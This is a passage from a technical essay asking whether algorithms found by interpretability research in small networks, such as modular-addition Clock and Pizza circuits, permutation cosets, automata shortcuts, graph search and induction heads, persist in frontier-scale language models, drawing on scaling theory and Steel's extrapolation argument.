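|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 leave 2. With k = 1 the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, whereas the Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 and 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are nearly opposite on the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre. A second frequency helps here too, since with k = 2 the factor for 6 + 3 is 0.90.

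This difference lets researchers tell the two algorithms apart. The score of the right answer depended strongly on a − b in the network with fixed attention, but barely in the ordinary one. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network's embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. Three circles gave 91.4% accuracy in that network and were enough for 100% in the ordinary one.

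None of this requires attention. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, with its weights set to cosine waves with random phases, gives the right sum with probability approaching 1 as the layer widens.

How well a formula fits a network's scores is a poor guide to which algorithm produced them. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that the Clock's waves explain 81% of the variation in artificial scores generated by the Pizza formula, and vice versa, so a fit of about 80% can't distinguish the two algorithms. Nanda's team had reported a fit of 95% for the Clock formula on their own network, well above what a pure Pizza network should produce.

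Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention continuously, from fixed to fully learned. Networks learned the Pizza when attention was weak and the Clock when it was strong, with a sharp transition between them. The transition came at a higher attention strength in wider networks, so some attention strengths that gave a Clock in a narrow network gave a Pizza in a wide one. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had clearly circular embeddings. The figures for two, three and four layers were 10%, 12% and 6%. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the team left how those networks work for later study.

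These results are a problem for the continuity argument. The networks all did the same task perfectly, and they differed in width by a factor of at most 16 and in depth by a factor of four. Even so, size affected which procedure they learned, and their answers would not have revealed the difference.

### Composing permutations

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set in which one element changes nothing and every step can be undone. Another is combining permutations, or shuffles. A permutation of five items rearranges them, and doing one permutation after another gives a third. There are only 120 permutations of five items, so a network can learn the whole table of combinations much as it learns a table of sums.

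Bilal Chughtai, Nanda and a third co-author proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that networks learn such tables by a generalisation of the Clock. Each group element has a corresponding matrix, and multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for their combination. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. On this account, a network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer by how closely its matrix matches the product. If that were right, the same algorithm would cover a very wide range of tasks.

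Four networks trained on addition modulo 113 from different random starts still used different sets of frequencies: 16, 30 and 56; 43, 49, 52 and 53; 19, 25, 33 and 56; and 11, 12 and 18. The proposed formula explained 95% to 98% of the variation in those networks' scores, but only 59% in a network trained on permutations of five items.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the permutation experiments with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a simple rule for whether a permutation is even or odd. Nearly all the neurons sorted permutations into cosets. A coset here is a set of permutations that share a property, such as all 24 that put item 5 in first place. A neuron assigns one number to the first permutation and another to the second, and the two numbers cancel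 if and only if the combined permutation has the property. Twenty-five yes-or-no facts of the form "item i is in place j" are enough to identify any permutation of five items.

The team tested some odd predictions of this explanation on 128 networks. Flipping the signs of both numbers should make no difference, since they would still cancel, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Flipping only one should ruin accuracy, which fell to 0%. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for both a zero sum and a negative sum, so the network needs extra neurons to distinguish them. Replacing each ReLU with an absolute value should therefore improve the network, even though it never trained with absolute values, an improvement the matrix account gives no reason to expect. Average loss fell from about two millionths to less than one trillionth.

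They argued that much of the earlier evidence fits both explanations. Counting how many cosets two permutations share gives scores that correlate with those the matrix algorithm would produce.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure that both teams had missed. The weights contain a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange, so the matrices are relevant after all. For five items, one such set is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions.

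They also set a harder test. A correct explanation should let them prove that the network is accurate with less work than running every input. Using their explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained, three times faster than checking every case. They couldn't prove anything useful with either of the earlier explanations alone. More than half of the networks still lack such a guarantee, so a better explanation may still be found.

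No one in this dispute doubted that the networks follow a compact procedure, but they disagreed about which one. Getting this far took three teams, even though the network had one hidden layer, every input could be listed, and the relevant mathematics had been studied for a century. Stander and colleagues concluded that a proposed mechanism is only a theory until someone has tried to disprove it.

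Researchers can also miss an algorithm if they use an unsuitable tool. Earlier researchers had looked at networks that multiply modulo a prime and found every frequency present, with no apparent pattern. Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents (9 × 27 is 3² × 3³, or 3⁵). Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, put the numbers in order of their exponents and found that the embedding had only four important frequencies. In this order, 496 of the 512 neurons each responded mainly to one frequency, whereas none did in the original order. The network apparently multiplies by running a Clock on the exponents. Nguyen saw this in about 80% of training runs, though the evidence consists of patterns in the weights and activations, without the ablations that made the addition case convincing.

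### One algorithm or several

By 2024, addition and permutations seemed to have different explanations, and addition alone had at least two. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all of these explanations describe versions of one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

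The exact theorem lets one find a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13, it must be 10. So one could add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the one number that fits both results. Numbers that share a remainder form a coset, so each smaller sum narrows the answer to one coset.

A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors for a network to use. McCracken and colleagues point out that a neuron tuned to one frequency still responds only to a group of numbers near each other on that frequency's circle, which they call an approximate coset. In the example modulo 7, for instance, only the candidates 1, 2 and 3 have positive scores at k = 1, and only 2, 5 and 6 do at k = 2. The right answer, 2, is the only number in both groups.

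They prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of making the correct answer's score higher than every other answer's by more than a tenth of the correct answer's score. In networks with one to four layers, the number of frequencies used did grow logarithmically. In the plain MLPs, they could replace every neuron with fitted sine waves and keep 100% accuracy. Transformers needed more complicated waves after the first layer.

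This account unifies the two algorithms, but it leaves out detail. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, which is the same search whether a programmer implements it with a queue or a linked list. Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm at that level of abstraction. But the Pizza formula predicts that a network will give a less confident answer to 6 + 3 than to 5 + 4, and the abstract algorithm is too coarse to predict this. Whether a frontier model uses "the same algorithm" as a small one will often depend on how much detail has to match. McCracken and colleagues also say they don't know why networks with trainable embeddings, or with more than one hidden layer, use a handful of frequencies when simpler ones use all of them.

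In December 2025 an overlapping group, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, argued in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that the Clock and Pizza networks hardly differ even in detail. They took all the neurons for one frequency together and examined the shape that the 3,481 input pairs make in the space of those neurons' inputs. If each neuron receives one wave in a plus one wave in b, and the two inputs play interchangeable roles, the shape can only be a disc, as in the Pizza, when the two waves are in step, or a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) when they are out of step. The single circle of angle sums that defines the Clock therefore can't occur at that stage.

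Across 703 trained networks, transformers with fixed attention and with learned attention both produced discs, and the two kinds were almost indistinguishable. The same was true of the two networks that Zhong's team had published as typical examples of Pizza and Clock. Only MLPs that received the two embeddings side by side formed a torus. The group concludes that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

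That conclusion is probably too strong. The group trained on 90% of the pairs modulo 59, with far weaker weight decay than Nanda's team used, and didn't examine the original network. Their result also concerns the inputs to the first layer of neurons, and a network can start from a disc or a torus there and still produce final scores that follow the Clock formula. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks that add modulo 31 produced such scores. Their values were between 0.976 and 0.990 on a scale where 1 means that the right answer's score doesn't depend on a − b. Zhong's example of a Clock had a value of 0.85, and the Pizza 0.17.

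In every revision of the explanation, these networks usually place numbers on circles, use a few frequencies, and pick the candidate on which the frequencies agree. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, although Zhong's team found many non-circular networks. Researchers keep revising their explanation of the middle of the computation, where the network combines a with b.

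### How far complete accounts reach

Networks much smaller than the addition transformer can also be hard to explain. AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI safety. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. It receives three numbers one at a time and outputs the position of the second largest with 98.5% accuracy.

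The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and does the same task for ten numbers, with 95.3% accuracy. ARC could say roughly what five of its sixteen hidden neurons compute: the largest number so far, the largest with one recent number left out, and differences between such quantities. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that gets 99%, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to anything in the hand-built one.

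ARC has not fully explained a network with 432 parameters, while other researchers say they have fully reverse-engineered one with 200,000. Part of the reason is that ARC sets a stricter standard. It wants to calculate a network's accuracy from the weights at least as efficiently as one could estimate it by trying random inputs. For an explanation to count as full understanding, the facts about the weights that one has to check, measured in bits, also mustn't exceed the amount of selection that training applied. ARC met this standard for a network with ten parameters, using about 40 bits, and correctly predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. The account of the addition transformer has gaps by comparison. In 79 of its 512 neurons, no single frequency explains more than 85% of the activity.

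The task also differs from modular addition, which has a finite table and an exact symmetry that push a network towards a tidy solution. Picking the second largest of ten real numbers has no such table, and a network that fails on one input in twenty may not contain a clean procedure. The causal claim about algorithms doesn't require ARC's kind of completeness. But AlgZoo gives reason to doubt that networks are transparent just because they are small, especially as the three networks that ARC describes in detail are recurrent networks even simpler than transformers.

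Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make networks that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), they trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then cut each model down to the smallest circuit that could still perform a given task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. On average over 20 tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

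The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. Near the start of the model, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark and another indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit could still do the task when the researchers disabled the rest of the model, and performance dropped sharply when they disabled only the circuit.

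Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. The team predicted that the model would make mistakes when a long list diluted the average or a stray bracket in an earlier comment raised it, and it made both, which supports their explanation. People can read this circuit completely, but it is a heuristic rather than an algorithm, because it works on short, ordinary lists and fails elsewhere.

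Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They don't expect to train a sparse frontier model.

They have therefore begun to connect sparse models to ordinary "dense" ones, whose weights are mostly nonzero. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. In the sparse model, they can find the signal for the type of quotation mark and change it from double to single. When they translated this change into a four-layer dense model, that model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with the colon at the end of a line of code worked less well.

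The team calls these results preliminary. To show that the dense model uses the same circuit, the researchers would also have to find the matching parts in it, delete them and see the ability disappear.

### The conditions of these experiments

The addition experiments show that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains almost all neural networks, can find a compact procedure that nobody programmed and that works on inputs outside the training data. Before 2023 it was reasonable to doubt this. The premise that small transformers learn algorithms is therefore true of some of them, under unusually favourable conditions.

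Each network had only one task, so no other task competed for its weights. Such competition doesn't always prevent a model from learning an algorithm, since *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a mechanism made of several number circles in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which also performs many other tasks. But that evidence comes from looking inside Llama, and studying the small networks could not have shown this.

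The training data also covered the whole domain evenly. The original network saw only 30% of the pairs, but each number from 0 to 112 appeared about 34 times in each position. The network only had to fill gaps in a table of familiar numbers. It couldn't have handled an unfamiliar one, because it learns each number's place on the circle separately, from examples that include that number. These experiments therefore can't test whether a network's procedure extends beyond the range of its training data, as schoolbook addition extends to longer numbers.

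The training procedure strongly favoured compact solutions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network with heavy weight decay for 40,000 passes over the same few thousand sums. With less weight decay, the network took much longer to generalise, and without weight decay or another form of regularisation, it kept memorising.

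## Theoretical reasons for mechanisms to persist or change with scale

Frontier models do not train under the conditions that produced compact procedures in the addition networks. Inferences from those networks to frontier models depend largely on the third premise of the continuity argument, that mechanisms change gradually with size. Nobody has followed one mechanism across all seven orders of magnitude, so support for this premise comes partly from theories about what a network gains as it grows.

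### Larger models as smaller ones plus rarer skills

The quantization model is the theory that supports the premise most directly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, wanted to reconcile two facts. A language model's average loss falls smoothly with size, following a power law, yet particular abilities often appear suddenly. They propose that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, or "quanta". One quantum might retrieve a fact, another might run an algorithm. They make three assumptions:

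1. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and its performance depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first. A larger network gets further down the same list.
3. The frequencies with which predictions call for the different quanta follow a power law.

The smooth curve follows from these. Suppose each prediction depends on a single quantum, and the k-th most common quantum comes up with probability

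p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The loss on a prediction is b before the network learns the relevant quantum and a afterwards. A network that knows the first n quanta still loses an extra b − a on everything rarer, so its average loss is

L_n = a + (b − a) Σ_{k>n} p_k ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1)).

If each quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters learns roughly N/C quanta, and the loss above the floor a falls as N^(−α). Similarly, if a network needs τ examples to learn a quantum, a network trained on D examples learns quanta up to the nth, where D p_n = τ, and the loss above the floor falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

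Michaud and his co-authors measured α at about 0.083 in the Pythia models. At that value, making a model ten times larger removes only about 17% of the loss above the floor, because so much of that loss comes from rare skills.

The continuity argument depends on the second assumption. If it holds, a frontier model still has everything that smaller related models learned, so researchers who analyze a small model are studying the first items on the frontier model's list.

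The model works well on a dataset that the researchers built to match its assumptions. The dataset has 500 subtasks, each of which is to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contain an odd number of ones, and the subtasks' frequencies follow a power law. As the hidden layer grew from 10 to 500 neurons, networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order from most common to rarest. Each subtask went from unsolved to solved at a particular size, while the average loss fell smoothly.

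The evidence from Pythia is weaker. Loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which fits the theory only if several quanta contribute to each token. The researchers also grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters mattered for predicting them. Many groups made sense, such as one of tokens that continue number sequences. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, whereas the theory predicts −1.08. The measured exponent is uncertain by at least 0.2, so this is a weak test. The researchers mention the possibility that scaling completely changes what networks learn.

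The theory identifies a quantum by its effect on the loss, so two models could share a skill but use different mechanisms for it. A small model might predict the last digit of a sum with a heuristic and a large one with an algorithm, and the loss curve could look much the same as if both used the same mechanism.

Later work supports the idea of sudden steps better than that of a single fixed list. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Whether they varied training time, data or model size, most of a token's improvement came in one short stretch, and the timing of those stretches was enough to reconstruct the smooth overall curve. But they fitted each token's loss with a curve that allows only one step, so the method would tend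 to miss the multi-step improvements that Michaud's team saw. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law of subtasks from the structure of the data but suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model accurately predicts the effect of adding parameters but usually underestimates the effect of longer training.

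Frequency also can't be the only thing that determines the order of learning. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks to compute whether 16 bits contain an odd number of ones. The task was learned by 27 of 40 networks when the training data also included the four 4-bit problems that make it up, and by none of 40 when the data contained only the 16-bit problem. A network trained on one task may therefore never learn something that a network trained on broader data often learns.

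Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, found that real language models acquire abilities in a fairly stable order. They tracked 91 simple tasks during the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The orders in which models reached a fixed accuracy on these tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. Models usually learned a combined task no earlier than its components, but in 22 of 76 cases they learned it before at least one component. Agreement between models also dropped substantially when the team measured each model against its own best performance instead of a fixed accuracy. These results are decent evidence that models share an order of abilities, but a shared order does not establish that they share mechanisms.

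### Networks of different widths

A second argument for persistence concerns width, the number of neurons or dimensions in each layer. As a network widens, the effects of its random starting weights tend to average out, and its behaviour can approach a limit. This limit depends on the parameterisation, meaning how the initial weights and learning rates change with width. Under some choices, the internal features of a very wide network hardly change during training. Under maximal update parameterisation, or μP, the network keeps learning features however wide it gets.

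Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained image and language networks of many widths under μP. As the networks widened, their losses, predictions on individual test items, distributions of neuron activity and attention weights all became more alike. A width of 128 was close to the infinite-width limit on an easy image task. Getting that close took a width of about 512 on ImageNet, a harder image task, and about 4,000 on a collection of Wikipedia text. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, so realistic language models may be wide enough to approach the limit.

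Finite-width networks may not stay close to the infinite-width limit for a whole training run. On the harder tasks, the narrower networks gradually fell behind, and the width needed to match the limit grew with training time. Averaging the predictions of many narrow networks didn't close the gap with a single wide one, so random variation doesn't fully explain the difference. Vyas and colleagues caution that they held training time fixed while varying width, whereas developers usually train larger models for longer.

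These results are the best theoretical support for gradual change, because they concern what happens inside the networks. But they compare networks with the same data and depth, both of which differ enormously between an addition network and a frontier model. Vyas's team also found larger differences between widths when networks saw the same data repeatedly, as the modular addition network did. Similar attention weights don't guarantee the same algorithm, either. In the networks Zhong and colleagues studied, changing only the width sometimes changed the algorithm from Clock to Pizza.

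### Memorising, partial rules and crowded neurons

A larger model has room to memorise more. A table of all two-digit sums has 10,000 entries. If each entry took one parameter, the table would use 5% of the addition transformer's parameters but only about one in 280 million of Kimi K3's.

Storing a table of memorised answers uses parameters that a frontier model could use to learn a rarer skill, but this loss shrinks as models grow. In the quantization model, a model that stores the table gives up the next skill, or quantum, on its list, and the larger the model, the rarer that quantum is. With α at 0.083, a model ten times larger loses about a twelfth as much by storing the same table. For large domains, a table would still be far too big. Growth could therefore push a model towards tables for small problems while leaving the pressure to find algorithms for large ones.

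Broad data can instead favor a rule that works only on easy cases. If most of the additions in a model's training text are easy, such a rule achieves most of the possible reduction in training loss on addition. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) showed that task frequency can change how networks learn. They trained networks on pairs of tasks in which the answer to one, the "parent", is an ingredient of the other, the "child". When the two came up about equally often, networks learned the parent first, which suggests that they built the child on top of it. When the child came up five times as often, they mostly learned the child first, apparently by a direct route, even though the functions to be learned were the same. The team hasn't tested this on natural language or large language models.

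Large models also have to fit many skills into the same neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network with more features than neurons stores them as overlapping directions in its activations. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained networks on two unrelated families of tasks, then removed as many neurons as they could while keeping the first family intact. Often the network could still partly do the second, because the two families shared neurons, although the amount of sharing varied with the random initialization. This overlap makes mechanisms harder to find. It may also affect which mechanisms can work, because features that share neurons interfere with one another, and a little interference can cause errors in a procedure that scores the right answer only slightly above the next best one. The Clock's margin is very small at a single frequency, so a model with heavy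 overlap might need more frequencies or a more robust method.

### Shortcuts through depth

A transformer's depth affects which algorithms it can implement. Many algorithms process their input one item at a time, updating a state as they go. The simplest machine that works this way is a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves to its next state based on the current state and the next item. A light switch is an example if each item either flips it or leaves it alone. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if each layer processed one item, a 100-layer model could process only 100 items.

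Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that far fewer layers are enough, because a network can combine the changes before applying them to a state. Two flips in a row amount to no change, and a flip followed by "leave alone" amounts to a flip. So the network can combine neighbouring inputs in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Eight inputs take three rounds and 100 take seven. The proof covers every finite automaton, using layers of moderate width and a depth that grows as the logarithm of the sequence length.

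For many automata, the required depth doesn't grow with input length. For the switch, one attention layer can count the flips and an MLP can then determine whether the count is odd. Such constant-depth solutions exist whenever the automaton can be suitably broken down into counters and resettable memories. The automaton that tracks shuffles of five objects can't be broken down this way, and a constant-depth solution for it would disprove a widely held conjecture in complexity theory.

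These shortcuts are correct on every input up to the length they were designed for, so they count as algorithms on that domain. The shortcuts that training finds are less reliable. Liu and Ash's team trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs, and the best runs scored above 99% on every finite automaton. But on the switch task, accuracy fell when the number of flips was unusual for the training data, and fell sharply on longer sequences, as one would expect if the network counts the flips and has memorised which counts are odd. Recurrent networks, which process inputs one at a time, had neither problem, and neither did transformers that weighted attention towards recent tokens and were trained to write out each intermediate state.

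A small, shallow network may use a shortcut because it lacks the capacity for any other method. A model with 100 layers can implement a wider range of procedures, and a model that writes out a chain of thought can carry out more sequential steps by generating more text. The small network's procedure is then a poor guide to the larger model's, even if both solve the task.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for these procedures in trained language models. The models read a sequence of up to 100 shuffles of three or five objects and had to give the objects' order after each one. The researchers worked out what results activation patching and linear probes (simple classifiers that read information out of activations) should give under each of four candidate algorithms. Nearly all the successful models fell into two groups.

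Models in the first group combine neighbouring shuffles in a tree, as in the logarithmic construction. Patching showed that each layer combines information from a stretch of the sequence about twice as long as in the layer before. Models in the second group first compute whether the whole sequence amounts to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then use a tree-like procedure to choose among the rest. The team found no sign of step-by-step simulation in either group. They treat the patching and probing results as necessary but not sufficient evidence for each algorithm.

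Models that used only the tree generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than models that started with the odd-or-even test. The models that started with the test still got the odd-or-even part right at lengths where their full answer was wrong.

Li and colleagues then asked what determines which mechanism a model learns. Model size had little effect. Architecture and starting weights mattered most. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two mechanisms, while Pythia models tended to learn the tree if they had already been trained on ordinary text and the other mechanism if they hadn't. Sometimes changing the order of the training examples was enough to switch which mechanism a model learned. Training on an intermediate task could also push models toward either mechanism.

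Premise 3 would predict the small effect of size, at least over the range that the team tested. But if the order of the examples can determine which mechanism a network learns, then finding a mechanism in one network isn't reliable evidence that another network of the same size uses it, let alone one a million times larger. The general method did carry over, since both groups combine shuffles hierarchically.

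### Learning to search

Graph search makes the role of data especially clear. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a network of one-way connections, a start and a goal, and asked for the next step on a path from the start to the goal. Many reasoning problems have this form, including finding a proof by chaining "if A then B" statements.

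They trained their main model, which had six layers and a hidden dimension of 16, on 883 million examples of graphs with up to 41 points. The model learned poorly from random graphs, because these rarely require looking more than a step or two ahead. The researchers then built a training set in which every search distance was equally common and simple heuristics didn't help. The same architecture trained on this set scored almost perfectly on all the test sets, including the random graphs.

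The team perturbed attention weights and inputs to reconstruct how the model reached its answers. For each point in the graph, the model stores the set of points reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets, so if 3 is reachable from 1, and 5 from 3, the layer can add 5 to the set for 1. The distance covered can grow exponentially with the number of layers, similar to the tree of shuffles. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses a related idea in a proof, splitting a long path into two shorter ones that the network has already stored.

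The algorithm that a model learned from distances up to 12 worked for 13 and 14 but no further. As the graphs got larger, the task became harder for transformers to learn, and adding parameters didn't help. Letting the models write out intermediate steps made the task easier, but they still did poorly on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues conclude that transformers probably won't acquire robust search through standard training at any scale. That conclusion extrapolates from small models trained on one task, so the reasons for distrusting the continuity argument also apply to it.

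*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why the choice of graphs matters so much. The researchers studied a simplified transformer that determines whether two points are connected. They prove that L layers can solve the problem exactly on graphs with a diameter (the longest of the shortest paths between connected points) of up to 3^L. Training on graphs within that limit pushes the model towards the exact algorithm, while training on graphs beyond it favours a heuristic based on how many connections each point has. In experiments, standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm once the researchers removed the graphs whose diameter was too large.

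Suppose most of the training graphs have a diameter of about 100. A four-layer model can handle diameters only up to 81, so it should learn the heuristic, while a five-layer model can handle 243 and should learn the algorithm. The mechanism would then change abruptly with depth, so failing to find an algorithm in a small network is weak evidence that a deeper one lacks it. The structure of the graphs also matters. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalisation on graphs made of separate chains.

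### From mice to humans

Biologists have a similar problem when they test a drug on mice. Mice are useful because researchers can do things to them that they can't do to people, but the results apply to people only if mice resemble them in the relevant way. To know that, researchers seem to need the knowledge about people that the tests were supposed to provide. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

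Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal, stage by stage. They then compare the animal with humans only at the stages where an important difference is most likely. They can often skip the earlier stages, because a difference there that affects the outcome should also show up later. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in rats but hardly at all in mice. Researchers can decide which animal is the better guide to humans by comparing how the three species' livers process the toxin, without testing whether it causes cancer in people. Mice are much better than rats at neutralising its dangerous breakdown product, and humans are more like rats in this respect.

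Steel contrasts this with simple induction, in which we assume that what holds in one population holds in a related one unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. The continuity argument is a simple induction, and the experiments on shortcuts, shuffles and search give specific reasons to doubt its conclusion.

Biologists can generalize from mice to humans partly because both species inherited much of their machinery from a common ancestor. A small network trained on addition and a frontier model each start from random weights, so any resemblance between them has to come from similar pressures during training.

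Differences in data look the most likely to break the inference from small models to frontier models. Changing only the training examples changed whether networks learned to search, which method they used for a task, and how they tracked shuffles. Depth and written-out reasoning come next, because they make new procedures possible. Width alone looks less likely to break the inference if the parameterisation is suitable. All of these threaten the claim that frontier models use the same algorithm as small ones much more than the claim that they use some algorithm.

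For addition, process tracing suggests looking at the step where the network combines the two numbers. Clock and Pizza networks both place numbers on circles, so finding circles in a frontier model wouldn't show whether it uses either method, or which one. Researchers who skip earlier stages, as Steel allows, would still have to delete the stage they compare and see whether addition fails, because a second mechanism could bypass that stage through the residual stream.

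## The same mechanisms compared across model sizes

The induction head is the best-documented mechanism found in both tiny transformers and much larger ones. It continues repeated sequences, and researchers have worked out its procedure directly from the weights of models with only two attention layers. They can also look for it in larger models and delete it there, so it is a good test of whether mechanisms persist as models grow.

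### How an induction head works

Suppose the text so far consists of the tokens "Mrs", "Dursley", "met", "Mrs", and the model has to predict the fifth. Two attention heads in different layers share the work:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at position 2 now contains "Dursley" and also the information that "Mrs" came before it.
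2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "Mrs", with the copied information at each earlier position. Position 2 matches, so the head attends there.
3. The induction head reads "Dursley" from position 2 and raises its score as the next token.

The circuit needs two layers because position 2 has to match based on the token before it, and the residual stream at position 2 contains no information about that token until the first head writes it there. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) confirms this dependence in language models with 127 million parameters. Deleting both previous-token heads cut one induction head's score, a measure of how strongly it shows induction behaviour, from 0.70 to 0.01.

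Induction heads implement an algorithm for continuing repeated sequences. It is compact and works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. For predicting ordinary text, it is only a heuristic. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares a model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after its induction heads formed. The model got better at finishing the word "Dursleys", which had appeared before, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

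Olsson and her co-authors couldn't work out the procedure from the weights of larger models, which have MLP layers, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. They tested heads on repeated strings of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, and must raise that token's score. In GPT-2, the team saw evidence of a second mechanism that passes this test, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then attends one place further on. So two models can both have induction heads and still use different algorithms at this level of detail, much as Clock and Pizza networks both add correctly using different algorithms.

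### Six arguments for induction heads at every size

Olsson and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, had a much larger role for these heads in mind than copying. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to do better on later parts, without any change to its weights. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Their evidence came from 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and they graded each of their six arguments by the kind of support it gives:

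| Argument | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Induction heads form just as in-context learning improves | Correlational | Correlational |
| 2. Making the heads easier to form brings the improvement forward | Interventional | Interventional, weak |
| 3. Deleting the heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | No experiment |
| 4. Some of the same heads translate and match abstract patterns | None offered | Plausibility |
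| 5. The known mechanism should help with in-context learning | Mechanistic | Mechanistic, weaker |
| 6. Small and large models look alike on every measurement | None offered | Analogy |

In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss) within a narrow window early in training, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never improved much. But both changes could result from something else the models learn at that point, such as a general ability to combine heads from different layers. The team also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so the shared timing is weaker evidence for those models.

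The second argument goes some way towards ruling out coincidence. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one. Olsson's team changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding token:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns for each head. The mixing does the job of the previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change showed the sudden improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. That makes induction the simplest mechanism that can produce the improvement, though larger models may have others.

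Only deleting the induction heads gave strong causal evidence, and the team did this only in models with up to six layers. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, deleting the heads also clearly reduced in-context learning, but the team was less sure that the heads accounted for most of it, because attention and MLP layers can produce it together.

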